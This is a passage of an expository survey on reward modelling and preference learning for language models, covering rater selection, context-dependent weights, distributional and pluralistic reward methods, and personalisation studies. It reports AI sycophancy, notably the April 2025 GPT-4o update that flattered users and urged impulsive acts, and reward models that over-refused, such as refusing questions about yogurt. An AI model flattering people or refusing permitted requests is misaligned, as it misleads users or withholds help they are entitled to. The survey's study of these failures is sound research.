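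Suppose the stronger model is also the blunter one. Wary users who read both replies carefully but choose the stronger model only half the time would look the same as users who choose at random. The filter would then discard them, although such people were already scarce among the annotators. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, but this again requires a developer to know which differences matter.

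### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Careful users can also reward the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

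If a flattering reply loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 from thumbs ratings, the combined score favors flattery once the thumbs ratings have more than a third of the total weight. OpenAI published neither the real weights nor the effect of each change on its own, so we can't tell from the episode how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also watched user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it decided to withdraw the update. The contrast is therefore partly between users' first reactions and what became apparent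 once the model was widely used.

Recent evidence suggests that preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy in general, is not its only source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. Before preference training, models trained on example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came in a later stage of training on checkable answers, after which OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 94% of the time, up from 82%.

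*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), however, cites earlier work finding that preference datasets reward answers that protect a user's self-image. Both findings can be true, because a model that already flatters people may produce only flattering candidate answers, which leaves preference training little to change. The results from open models are also consistent with OpenAI's account, which concerns a new signal from live users.

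### Can raters tell comfort from agreement?

Emotional support is hard to evaluate with any kind of feedback, because an answer can both comfort and mislead someone. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that labels that reward affirmation train models to confuse support with endorsement.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary raters can separate the two. GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two AI judges scored the nearly 9,000 answers on how far each soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the writer's own view of what had happened and who was to blame. Answers in both roles soothed more than the default answers did. The friend answers also endorsed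 more and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist answers did the opposite.

Then 94 American adults rated 90 of the answers, with about three people per answer. They found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). When asked directly about endorsement, a majority spotted 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

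The experts' judgments of endorsement were also unreliable, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 between them, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Agreement with the two experts' average was 0.63 and 0.65 for the AI judges and 0.41 for the averaged lay ratings. Averaging the experts' ratings removes some individual quirks, so these figures don't mean that the AI judges were better than the experts.

Despite the paper's title, the raters were in the position of annotators, because they were reading strangers' posts. Someone in distress might notice more or less than they did. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they accept that it can be right to agree with a person who has been treated unfairly. But the result suggests that training a reward model on helpfulness ratings would do little to raise or lower its scores for endorsement. The weight the model gives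 endorsement would then depend on the base model, or on whatever else differed between the answers.

### The missing comparison

There is good evidence that the choice of raters can change which model wins, and that quick reactions from users can reward behaviour that a developer later regrets. A laboratory's annotators plausibly weigh caution against helpfulness differently from its users, but this remains an inference because none of these studies showed the same pair of answers to both the user who asked the question and an annotator who didn't.

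Such a test would be fairly simple to run. In the opening example, annotators chose the number of tablets 78% of the time, and reweighting them to match the users lowered this to 48%. Suppose the people who had asked about painkillers chose it 60% of the time. The make-up of the pool would then have raised the annotators' figure by 30 percentage points, and judging for a stranger would have lowered it by 12. Asking the same users again a week later would show whether they still preferred the answer they had first chosen.

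## Does one weighting hold across contexts?

Someone who wants a cautious answer about her heart medicine may want a blunt one about her cover letter, because the balance she wants depends on what she is asking about. A developer who pools her choices from both conversations will see a split that is easy to mistake for disagreement or carelessness.

### Context, noise and disagreement

People describe such shifts when asked. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), an interview study, most participants wanted little or no empathy from a chatbot for practical tasks, but more in personal conversations. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews earlier research on how people like an assistant to communicate. In most of those studies, no style was always better, because preferences depended on the task, the circumstances and people's prior knowledge.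 In one that used screenshots, a formal chatbot seemed more appropriate than a casual one only when it asked for someone's medical history, but when people used a live chatbot, the two styles differed only in how warm they seemed.

As the painkiller example showed, repeating a question separates lasting disagreement from noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give the exact relation:

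(chance that two people choose differently) − (chance that one person chooses differently when asked twice) = τ / 2

If one answer counts as +1 and the other as −1, τ is the variance between people in the average answer each would give over many repetitions. In the painkiller example, two random people choose differently 42% of the time in either population. In the mild population, one person asked twice also chooses differently 42% of the time, so τ is 0. People in the divided population never change their answer, which makes τ 0.84.

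People forced to choose between two answers may also have no preference and pick at random, and their choices won't show this. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an even split can come from pure noise, a lasting division, or a population in which nobody prefers either answer. Letting people decline to choose reveals how many have no preference, which repeating the question does not.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Some variation within a person is therefore noise. But the woman with the heart medicine would easily give consistent answers to repeated questions, because next week she would still want caution about the medicine and bluntness about the letter. To see her weights change,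 someone has to compare her choices across different questions.

### What a fixed weighting gets wrong

Let the score be

r = w_d × directness + w_c × caution

and let her weights (w_d, w_c) be (1, 3) for heart medicine and (3, 1) for cover letters. She compares a purely direct answer with a purely cautious one. The gap between their scores is w_d − w_c, which is −2 for the medicine and +2 for the letter, so she picks the direct answer 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

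A fixed weighting gives both topics the same gap. If half her comparisons concern each topic, she picks the direct answer half the time overall, and the fitted gap is 0. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.365 for weights that change with the topic. If four-fifths of the comparisons concern cover letters, the fitted gap becomes 0.99, even though her preferences haven't changed. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy then almost always answers directly, even about heart medicine.

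More generally, let w(x) be the right weights in context x. The fixed vector closest to them on average is their mean, w̄, and the remaining error is

min over w of E‖w(x) − w‖² = E‖w(x) − w̄‖²

which is the variance of the weights across contexts. Hu and Ahn (2026), in *OTSS*, a paper on decision systems in general, prove this for weights that blend two fixed vectors. In the example with equal numbers of comparisons, w̄ is (2, 2) and the error is 2. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

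A real reward model doesn't have to use fixed weights. Its input includes the prompt, and a large network can reward directness after a prompt about a cover letter and caution after one about medicine. One score can therefore contain many weightings, as long as the input shows which one applies. If a doctor and a patient type the same question about a dose, the reward model has to score the answers identically for both. When the prompt x leaves a context z open, the most accurate prediction it can make is the average

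P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · σ(gap in context z)

so the pooling problem returns within a single prompt.

A reward model must have the context in its input to adjust its weighting to that context, but this is not sufficient. The reward model that favoured refusals to questions about yogurt did so even though the word "yogurt" was in its input.

Developers who combine several reward signals often set one weight by hand for all prompts, which again fixes the weight vector. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a simplified model of training to calculate how much weight a secondary signal can have before it takes over from the main one. This limit differs between prompts and is zero for some, so the only single weight within the limit for every prompt is zero.

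### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains comparisons made by two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply at each step. In the other, they tried to get harmful replies and marked the more harmful one, so the other reply was treated as the preferred one for harmlessness.

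In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of comparison separately and on both together, without indicating which criterion applied. They also introduced distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version gives each answer a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If answer a beats answer b, the loss is

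loss = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. Training can therefore account for a close split by widening the spreads instead of moving the means together. A second version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed list of evenly spaced scores.

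To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, they calculate

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

where Var(μ) is the variance of the mean scores across answers. The measure is close to 1 when answers differ much more from one another than each answer's score varies with the hidden context. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed the mixture even though the models had no labels for the criterion. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, which is the same order at a much lower level. A single value of r² therefore means little without another from the same version to compare it with.

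The spread also makes it possible to rank answers more cautiously, by the low end of each distribution instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, which for a bell curve is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −0.33, so it ranks below a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores 0.30.

They tested the models on prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Each prompt came with one safe reply and one harmful one. They also checked how often each model picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts.

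| Reward model | Comparisons used in training | Harmful reply ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with bell curves, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL with bell curves, low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with fixed scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
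| DPL with fixed scores, low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When answers were ranked by mean score, the DPL models did worse on safety than the standard model trained on the same data. The improvement came entirely from ranking by the low end of each answer's score distribution, which is itself a value judgment. Ranking this way penalises any answer with a wide spread of scores, so it would also count against a religious reply to a grieving user that some people love and others dislike.

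The criterion was probably not fully hidden either. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness conversations were trying to provoke the model, so a reward model could often infer the criterion from the prompt. This would be harder for prompts that resemble both kinds of conversation, as the test prompts were designed to do.

These figures are old and don't show how current models respond to such prompts. Later work also raised doubts about the data and the method. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, found quality problems in the dataset and a failure to define what harmlessness means. It also found that models trained on the dataset were more overcautious about some demographic groups than others. If annotators understood "harmless" in different ways, that would fit the lower r² for the harmlessness comparisons.

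In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested the bell-curve loss on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair. It predicted annotators' choices 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for standard Bradley–Terry models. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 at detecting pairs that strongly divided annotators, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard models scored slightly below chance. A revised loss that also used ties and the strength of each preference raised accuracy to 66% and 68%, and the detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58.

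It is evidently easier to detect that a dataset mixes two sharply different criteria than to find which pairs people disagree on. The result of Saravanan and colleagues helps explain why. When each pair has only one anonymous choice, the data for that pair can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise, so the learned spread depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and on how the network generalizes from similar pairs.

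### Which values need an adjustable weight?

Changing the weights matters only when values favour different answers. If one answer is both more correct and more helpful than another, it ranks higher under any positive weights, whatever the context. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured the conflict rate, which is how often helpfulness and a second objective favour different answers, excluding ties. They then trained models with different weights and checked whether both objectives improved.

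Their training method adapts direct preference optimization. The data consists of helpfulness comparisons, and the loss is

loss = −log σ((β · d − (1 − w) · m) / w)

Here β · d is the policy's implicit score gap between winner and loser, m is the gap that a separate reward model gives them on the second objective, and w is the weight on helpfulness. If g is the gap that best explains the helpfulness choices, the loss is lowest when β · d = w · g + (1 − w) · m. The policy thus learns a weighted sum of the two gaps, with a weight the developer chose openly.

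| Second objective | Source of ratings | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Greater length | People | 22.6% | Only 0.9 |
| Conciseness | People | 77.4% | None |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 16.4% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | None |
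| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | None |

For the human ratings, which come from the original HelpSteer dataset, the conflict rate was a good guide to where an adjustable weight is needed. One model can serve both helpfulness and correctness, so they don't need an adjustable weight between them, but length does need one. The rates for greater length and conciseness add up to 100% because both come from the same ratings, read in opposite directions.

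The guide failed for the GPT-4 ratings, which come from UltraFeedback. Training lowered scores for the second objective at every weight, even though conflict rates were moderate. But the trained models also wrote very long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition during generation, scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict therefore seems to have come from this repetition, although the reward model used for scoring may just score repetitive text lower.

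Helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict in another experiment, which used the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Training a separate model for every balance would be expensive, so the researchers trained models at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and tried two ways of covering the values in between. For a target of 0.3, a developer could use the nearest trained model or average the parameters of the models trained at 0.2 and 0.4.

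On average, the nearest models' scores differed from those of models trained directly at the target weights by 1.06 on helpfulness and 2.32 on harm. The merged models' scores differed by 1.11 and 1.18. Merging was closer overall, but its helpfulness score was far off at a target weight of 0.9. Each model came from a single training run, and every target was halfway between two trained weights, so it is unclear how well merging works elsewhere.

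### Learning weights that vary with context

An adjustable weight still leaves someone to adjust it for each conversation. Hu and Ahn study how to learn the whole function w(x) from past decisions and their outcomes. A pooled model uses the same weights everywhere, and hard segmentation sorts contexts into groups with separate weights. Their own method, soft segmentation, blends several weight vectors:

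w(x) = α₁(x) · β₁ + … + α_K(x) · β_K

Each β_k is a fixed vector of weights, and the shares α_k(x) depend on the context and add up to 1. A question about whether to mention a heart condition in a cover letter could then use a mixture of the medical and writing weights, whereas hard segmentation would have to use only one set.

Hard segments also use data less efficiently when the right weights change gradually. Using more segments tracks the changes more closely but leaves fewer examples in each. When the number of segments is chosen to best balance these effects, eight times as much data cuts the squared error to about a quarter. Soft segmentation cuts it to about an eighth, provided that the true weights are a blend of the segments' weights and the shares in that blend are known.

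Pooling can still be more accurate than fitting each context separately when the weights vary little or data is scarce. Suppose the gap between two answers is 0.2 in one context and 0.6 in another, and both contexts are equally common. Pooling gives about 0.4 for both, which adds a squared error of 0.04 that more data doesn't remove. Separate fitting avoids that error but halves the data for each estimate, which roughly doubles the squared error due to chance. The pooled estimate is more accurate below about 100 comparisons in total. If the gaps were −2 and +2, separate fitting would be more accurate after a handful of comparisons.

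In Hu and Ahn's simulations, a pooled model with one weighting for all contexts did much worse than soft segmentation in one test and about as well in another. They measured regret, the value lost by not making the best decision. With two weight vectors that blended smoothly, average regret was 0.223 for the pooled model, 0.128 for learned hard segments and 0.014 for soft segmentation. In a harder test with five blended vectors, the pooled model had the lowest regret at 0.602, with soft segmentation nearly level at 0.605. With more data, soft segmentation did slightly better, at 0.553 compared with 0.567 for the pooled model. None of these tests involved language models. The most realistic one used real households' shopping data, but the researchers made up the weights.

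In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) merged language models trained for separate objectives. They found that the best merging proportions differ between safe and risky prompts, even for a user who always wants an equal balance. This user's desired weights stay the same, and only the proportions needed to achieve them change. Using the desired weights directly as merging proportions lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on a summarization task.

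Kong and colleagues prove that varying the proportions with the prompt and between the network's layers can reach trade-offs that fixed proportions can't. Their experiments suggest that the variation between layers matters a lot. A version that adapted to the prompt but used the same proportions in every layer was one of the two weakest they tested.

### Does supplying the context remove the disagreement?

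If disagreement came only from missing context, adding the context should make it disappear. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split a reward model's error into two parts:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Here Δ is the true score gap between two answers and Δ̂ is the estimated gap, while c is the true context and ĉ is the context the model infers. The first part is the error in the estimated gap when the context is right, and the second is the change caused by inferring the wrong context. For example, suppose a doctor's true gap in favour of the direct answer is 2, and the model estimates 1.5 for doctors and −1.5 for patients. The error is 0.5 when the model infers the right context, and mistaking the doctor for a patient adds 3, for a total of 3.5.

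To test the first part, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer to a prompt depends entirely on the context. Without the context, every model performed close to chance. With it, people in a small check agreed with the intended answer 95% to 97% of the time, and a reward model trained on such examples did so 96% to 98% of the time. However, the researchers had designed the examples to be easy once the context was known.

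Adding context improved predictions of ordinary choices much less. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the same reward model predicted 77.2% of users' choices without added context. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible context from the prompt and the two answers, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which answer the user chose. The last figure probably overstates how much context can explain, because a context written after the choice can justify even a random click.

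Noise in people's choices limits how accurately a model can predict them, whatever the context. In the three-day retest, participants preferred the same answer in 68% of comparisons. If their choices on the two occasions were independent, even a model with each person's exact probabilities could predict at most 80% of them, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This limit is approximate, because only ten people took part and some may have switched to "about the same" instead of to the other answer.

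The benefit also depends on what counts as context. In the examples written by GPT-4 Turbo, some contexts gave a criterion, such as a formal and technical tone, and others described the user's situation. GPT-4 Turbo itself picked the intended answer 90% of the time when given the criterion but only 75% when given the situation. A criterion leaves less to interpret because it nearly states the preference. Pitis and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, the context could simply name the preferred answer, and finding the right context would then be as hard as writing the answer.

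*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, identifies causes of disagreement that differ in the same way. When a prompt has more than one reasonable reading, a sentence about the user's purpose could often resolve the disagreement. When people disagree about length, the missing information may be that one person likes short answers and another likes long ones. Adding that information would improve the predictions, but the two people would still want different weights.

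## Can a model keep several weightings instead of one?

A single compromise on answer length will suit neither someone who wants detail nor someone who wants brevity. A developer could instead train a set of reward functions or fit separate weights for each user, then choose among these weightings when someone asks a question. How to judge such a system depends on what it is meant to do.

### Three goals that need different tests

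In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate three goals that researchers often mix together. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their city should have more car-free streets. Overton pluralism means covering the reasonable positions, such as many more car-free streets, more with exemptions, or no change. The answer should include the positions that real people support. Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective, for example that access for people with limited mobility comes first. The answer has to be faithful to that perspective, not just change in response to it. Distributional pluralism means giving each view as often as a population holds it. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three positions, the model's answers over many conversations should split the same way.

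A model can match a population's overall split and still be wrong about the groups within it. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 percentage points for each, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct. So a developer has to decide whose shares the model should match before testing it. Dividing people into smaller groups reveals more of these errors, but it also makes the measured human shares less certain. With 25 respondents, a measured share of 50% could plausibly reflect a true share anywhere from 30% to 70%.

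Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate task, because a system that predicts one user's preferences well may still cover a population badly. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 stated both a goal and a real population to compare with. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

### Reward functions that split as people do

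With a weak penalty, a single reward function turned a 70% preference for the number of tablets into near certainty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace it with a small set of reward functions, each of which can train its own policy. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The share of the set that favours answer y₁ over y₂ is

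p̂ = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If p* is the share of annotators who prefer y₁, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε

on average over prompts and pairs of answers. In the painkiller example, two functions with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and opposite rankings have no error. A single function ranks the answers the same way for everyone, so its error is at least 0.3² = 0.09. A set can even reproduce a Condorcet cycle. If three functions with equal weights copy the three groups' rankings, two-thirds of the weight favours A over B, B over C, and C over A.

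The set can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k annotators drawn at random, the expected squared error for a pair would be p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the error would be at most 0.01, a typical miss of no more than 10 percentage points, however large the population is. Halpern and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of 1/ε functions is always enough for an error of ε. But no one observes an annotator's complete preferences, and they also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known.

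Their training method therefore builds an approximate set one function at a time. The first reward model learns from the share of annotators who chose each answer, instead of a majority label. Each later model has the loss

loss = (p − p̂ − σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))²

where p is the recorded share and p̂ is the share that the existing set gives. If the first model ranks the number of tablets higher, then p̂ = 1 and p − p̂ = −0.3. Since σ can't be negative, training pushes the second model to score the referral as far above the number as it can. After adding a model, the procedure refits all the weights α, which in this case gives 0.7 and 0.3.

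The researchers trained eight small Llama-based reward models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four models were often enough to achieve a lower error than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at about six. This comparison is less demanding than it may seem because it counts only which answer scores higher, whereas a standard Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% split from one score gap of 0.85. The real advantage of using several models is that policy training can preserve the split, because each model is used to train a separate policy.

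The models in a set also ranked answers differently. On MultiPref, rank correlations between them ran from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. But pairwise shares can't show whether each model represents a viewpoint that some real person holds. Different sets of rankings can produce the same shares, so a perfectly calibrated set could include a model whose top answer is nobody's favourite.

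The method needs several judgments of each pair but no record of who made them. It also assumes that each annotator has a fixed ranking, so in the mild population from the painkiller example, where everyone leans the same way, a calibrated set would include a function for the 30% who always want the referral, even though no such people exist.

Once the policies exist, the system can show answers from all of them, combine those answers into one statement, pick the policy that best fits a preference the user declares, or draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights. These options correspond to the three goals and serve users differently. Random draws would produce the referral 30% of the time, regardless of whether the user wants it. On average, users in the divided population would get their preferred answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always giving the number would satisfy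 70% of them. Picking a policy by declared preference helps a new user only if she can describe what she wants and one of the policies matches it.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed after deriving their lower bound on a minority's loss, keeps separate reward models during training but produces one policy. It needs to know which choices came from the same annotator, though not which group she belongs to. The developer picks the number of groups, and a procedure called expectation–maximization alternates between two steps:

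1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes her recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

If one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.34. If another gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.18, so she joins the first group. The steps repeat until the groups settle. The policy then trains on

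maximise over π: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating 60 training users from two groups. By the fourth round, the procedure had sorted every user into the correct group. In three tests, the group treated as the minority preferred the trained policy to the original model 56% to 60% of the time. With a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mix, the figure was 45% to 46%. However, the new method seems to have learned from equally large groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an equal mix, which gave 52% to 54%. With only 50 test prompts, differences that small could easily be chance.

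A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worst off, because, as Shirali and colleagues showed, comparisons don't fix the zero point of anyone's reward. Even with comparable rewards, optimizing for the worst-off group ignores group size. If two groups want opposite answers and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, the best policy for the worst-off group gives each answer half the time, whether the smaller group is 40% of the population or 1%. A new user's choices can show which group she resembles, but she gets the same policy as everyone else.

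### Personal weights over shared dimensions

Sorting people into two groups is crude, and training a separate reward model for each person would take far more choices than most people will make. Recommendation systems face the same problem with films. Their usual solution is to learn a few dimensions of taste from everyone's data and then estimate only how much each person cares about each dimension. For answers, this gives

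r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y), with w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here R(x, y) lists the answer's scores on the shared dimensions, w_u holds user u's weights, w̄ is the part of the weights that all users share, and δ_u is how far user u departs from w̄.

Suppose the two dimensions are helpfulness and caution, and w̄ is (1.39, 0.54), the weights fitted to the painkiller choices at the start. The number then scores 0.85 higher than the referral, so a typical user chooses the number 70% of the time. A wary user with δ_u = (−0.50, 0.90) has weights of (0.89, 1.44). For her, the number scores 0.55 lower than the referral, and she chooses it 37% of the time. A user irritated by warnings might have δ_u = (0.30, −0.80). Her weight on caution would be negative, and she would choose the number 88% of the time.

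*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the shared dimensions and the personal weights together, but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. A user therefore can't penalise a dimension that others reward unless the model learns its opposite as an extra dimension. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction and introduces the split into w̄ and δ_u. On artificial users, many of whom wanted opposite things, its method predicted 89% of choices with one dimension, while LoRe predicted 51% with one and 89% with two.

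Reward Basis Decomposition minimises the usual logistic loss plus two penalties:

λ_pop · ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · average of ‖V δ_u‖²

The matrix V turns weights on the shared dimensions into weights on the answer's embedding. The second penalty keeps a user's weights close to the population's until her choices provide evidence that hers differ.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can also describe a user by an ideal point, with answers scoring higher the closer they are to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from all users. Suppose one prototype has a length of 0 and another a length of 10, on some scale. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an ideal length of 7, so she prefers an answer at 6 to one at 10. A fixed weight on length can't express a preference for a middle length, because it always favours either longer or shorter answers. But the prototypes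 can't represent a user whose ideal length is 15, because their weighted average is always between 0 and 10.

All three methods need data showing which user made each choice. For a new user, they keep the shared part fixed and fit only that user's few weights, starting from the population average if necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed per person then depends on the number of prototypes rather than the size of the embedding. But the proof requires the number of users to grow with the square of the embedding size, so an embedding of 1,000 numbers could need about a million users.

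A developer can produce an answer by sampling several candidates and returning the one with the highest personal score. Bose and colleagues suggest training one language model per dimension and combining the models according to the user's weights, which avoids training a new model for each person. Reward Basis Decomposition is a tool for inspecting reward models and doesn't use the scores to generate answers.

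### What the personal term adds for real people

The published results for these methods are less impressive than they first look. With ten comparisons per new user, PAL predicted 92% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 55% for earlier personalised training. But the labels in this test came from a rule about length, with a majority who always preferred longer summaries and a minority who always preferred shorter ones. On real people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL with a single prototype, which leaves no room for differences between users, did as well as the best existing method. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions had made the annotators' choices uniform.

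LoRe's best-known result comes from PRISM, where it reportedly predicted 71% of choices for both existing and new users, compared with 61% to 64% for one shared reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the software released with LoRe stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists. Every rejected answer therefore had extra brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. Correspondence with LoRe's creators indicated that the same fault had affected the published accuracies.

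They then measured the effect of the personal term by fitting their own method and setting every δ_u to zero. On the Community Alignment dataset, with 200 users and typically 225 comparisons from each, the full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal terms changed its accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the uncertainty of 0.19. The result was the same for the users with the most data. For 60 new users, personal weights were never more accurate than the population's, and after only five comparisons they were 1.2 points less accurate.

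The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On the artificial users, a person's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while shared weights predicted only 52%. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in PRISM's data, the fitted model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or any that the embeddings don't record, since the embeddings came from a reward model trained to give a response the same score for everyone. Personal weights that stay fixed across topics also can't capture the preferences of someone who wants caution about medicine and bluntness about a cover letter, because the two departures from the shared weights cancel out in a single δ_u.

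People's own judgments support the same conclusion. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned about two years later and compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second was a version trained further, with direct preference optimization, on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. The third learned from the same choices but also put ten learned, user-specific vectors before each prompt. These vectors are a personal mixture of shared components, much like the weights above, and a new user would get a generic set. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

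| Model | Picked as best first answer | Rating after the conversation (0–100) | Weekly price participants would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled choices, with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings therefore came from training on pooled choices. The personal vectors added 1.5 points, and after full conversations participants were about equally likely to rank either of the two trained models first. Out-of-date preferences probably don't explain the small gain, since 92% of participants said their 2023 description of their ideal AI still fitted. Comparison with a model tuned to a different participant would have been a stricter test, because the extra vectors might help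 a little even when they belong to someone else.

This experiment also casts doubt on results from simulated users, including those of MaxMin-RLHF. When GPT-4o played each participant and held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as people did. But it picked that participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

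### How well reward models follow different preferences

Newer benchmarks test whether a reward model can change its ranking when the preference changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 test items built from chat, writing, reasoning and safety requests. Each item has four answers that differ in style, such as formality or technical depth, and four versions of the prompt, each written so that a different answer fits best. In one version, the user asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and in another, the user wants it explained to teenagers at a safety workshop. Two paraphrases of each prompt test whether the ranking depends on the wording.

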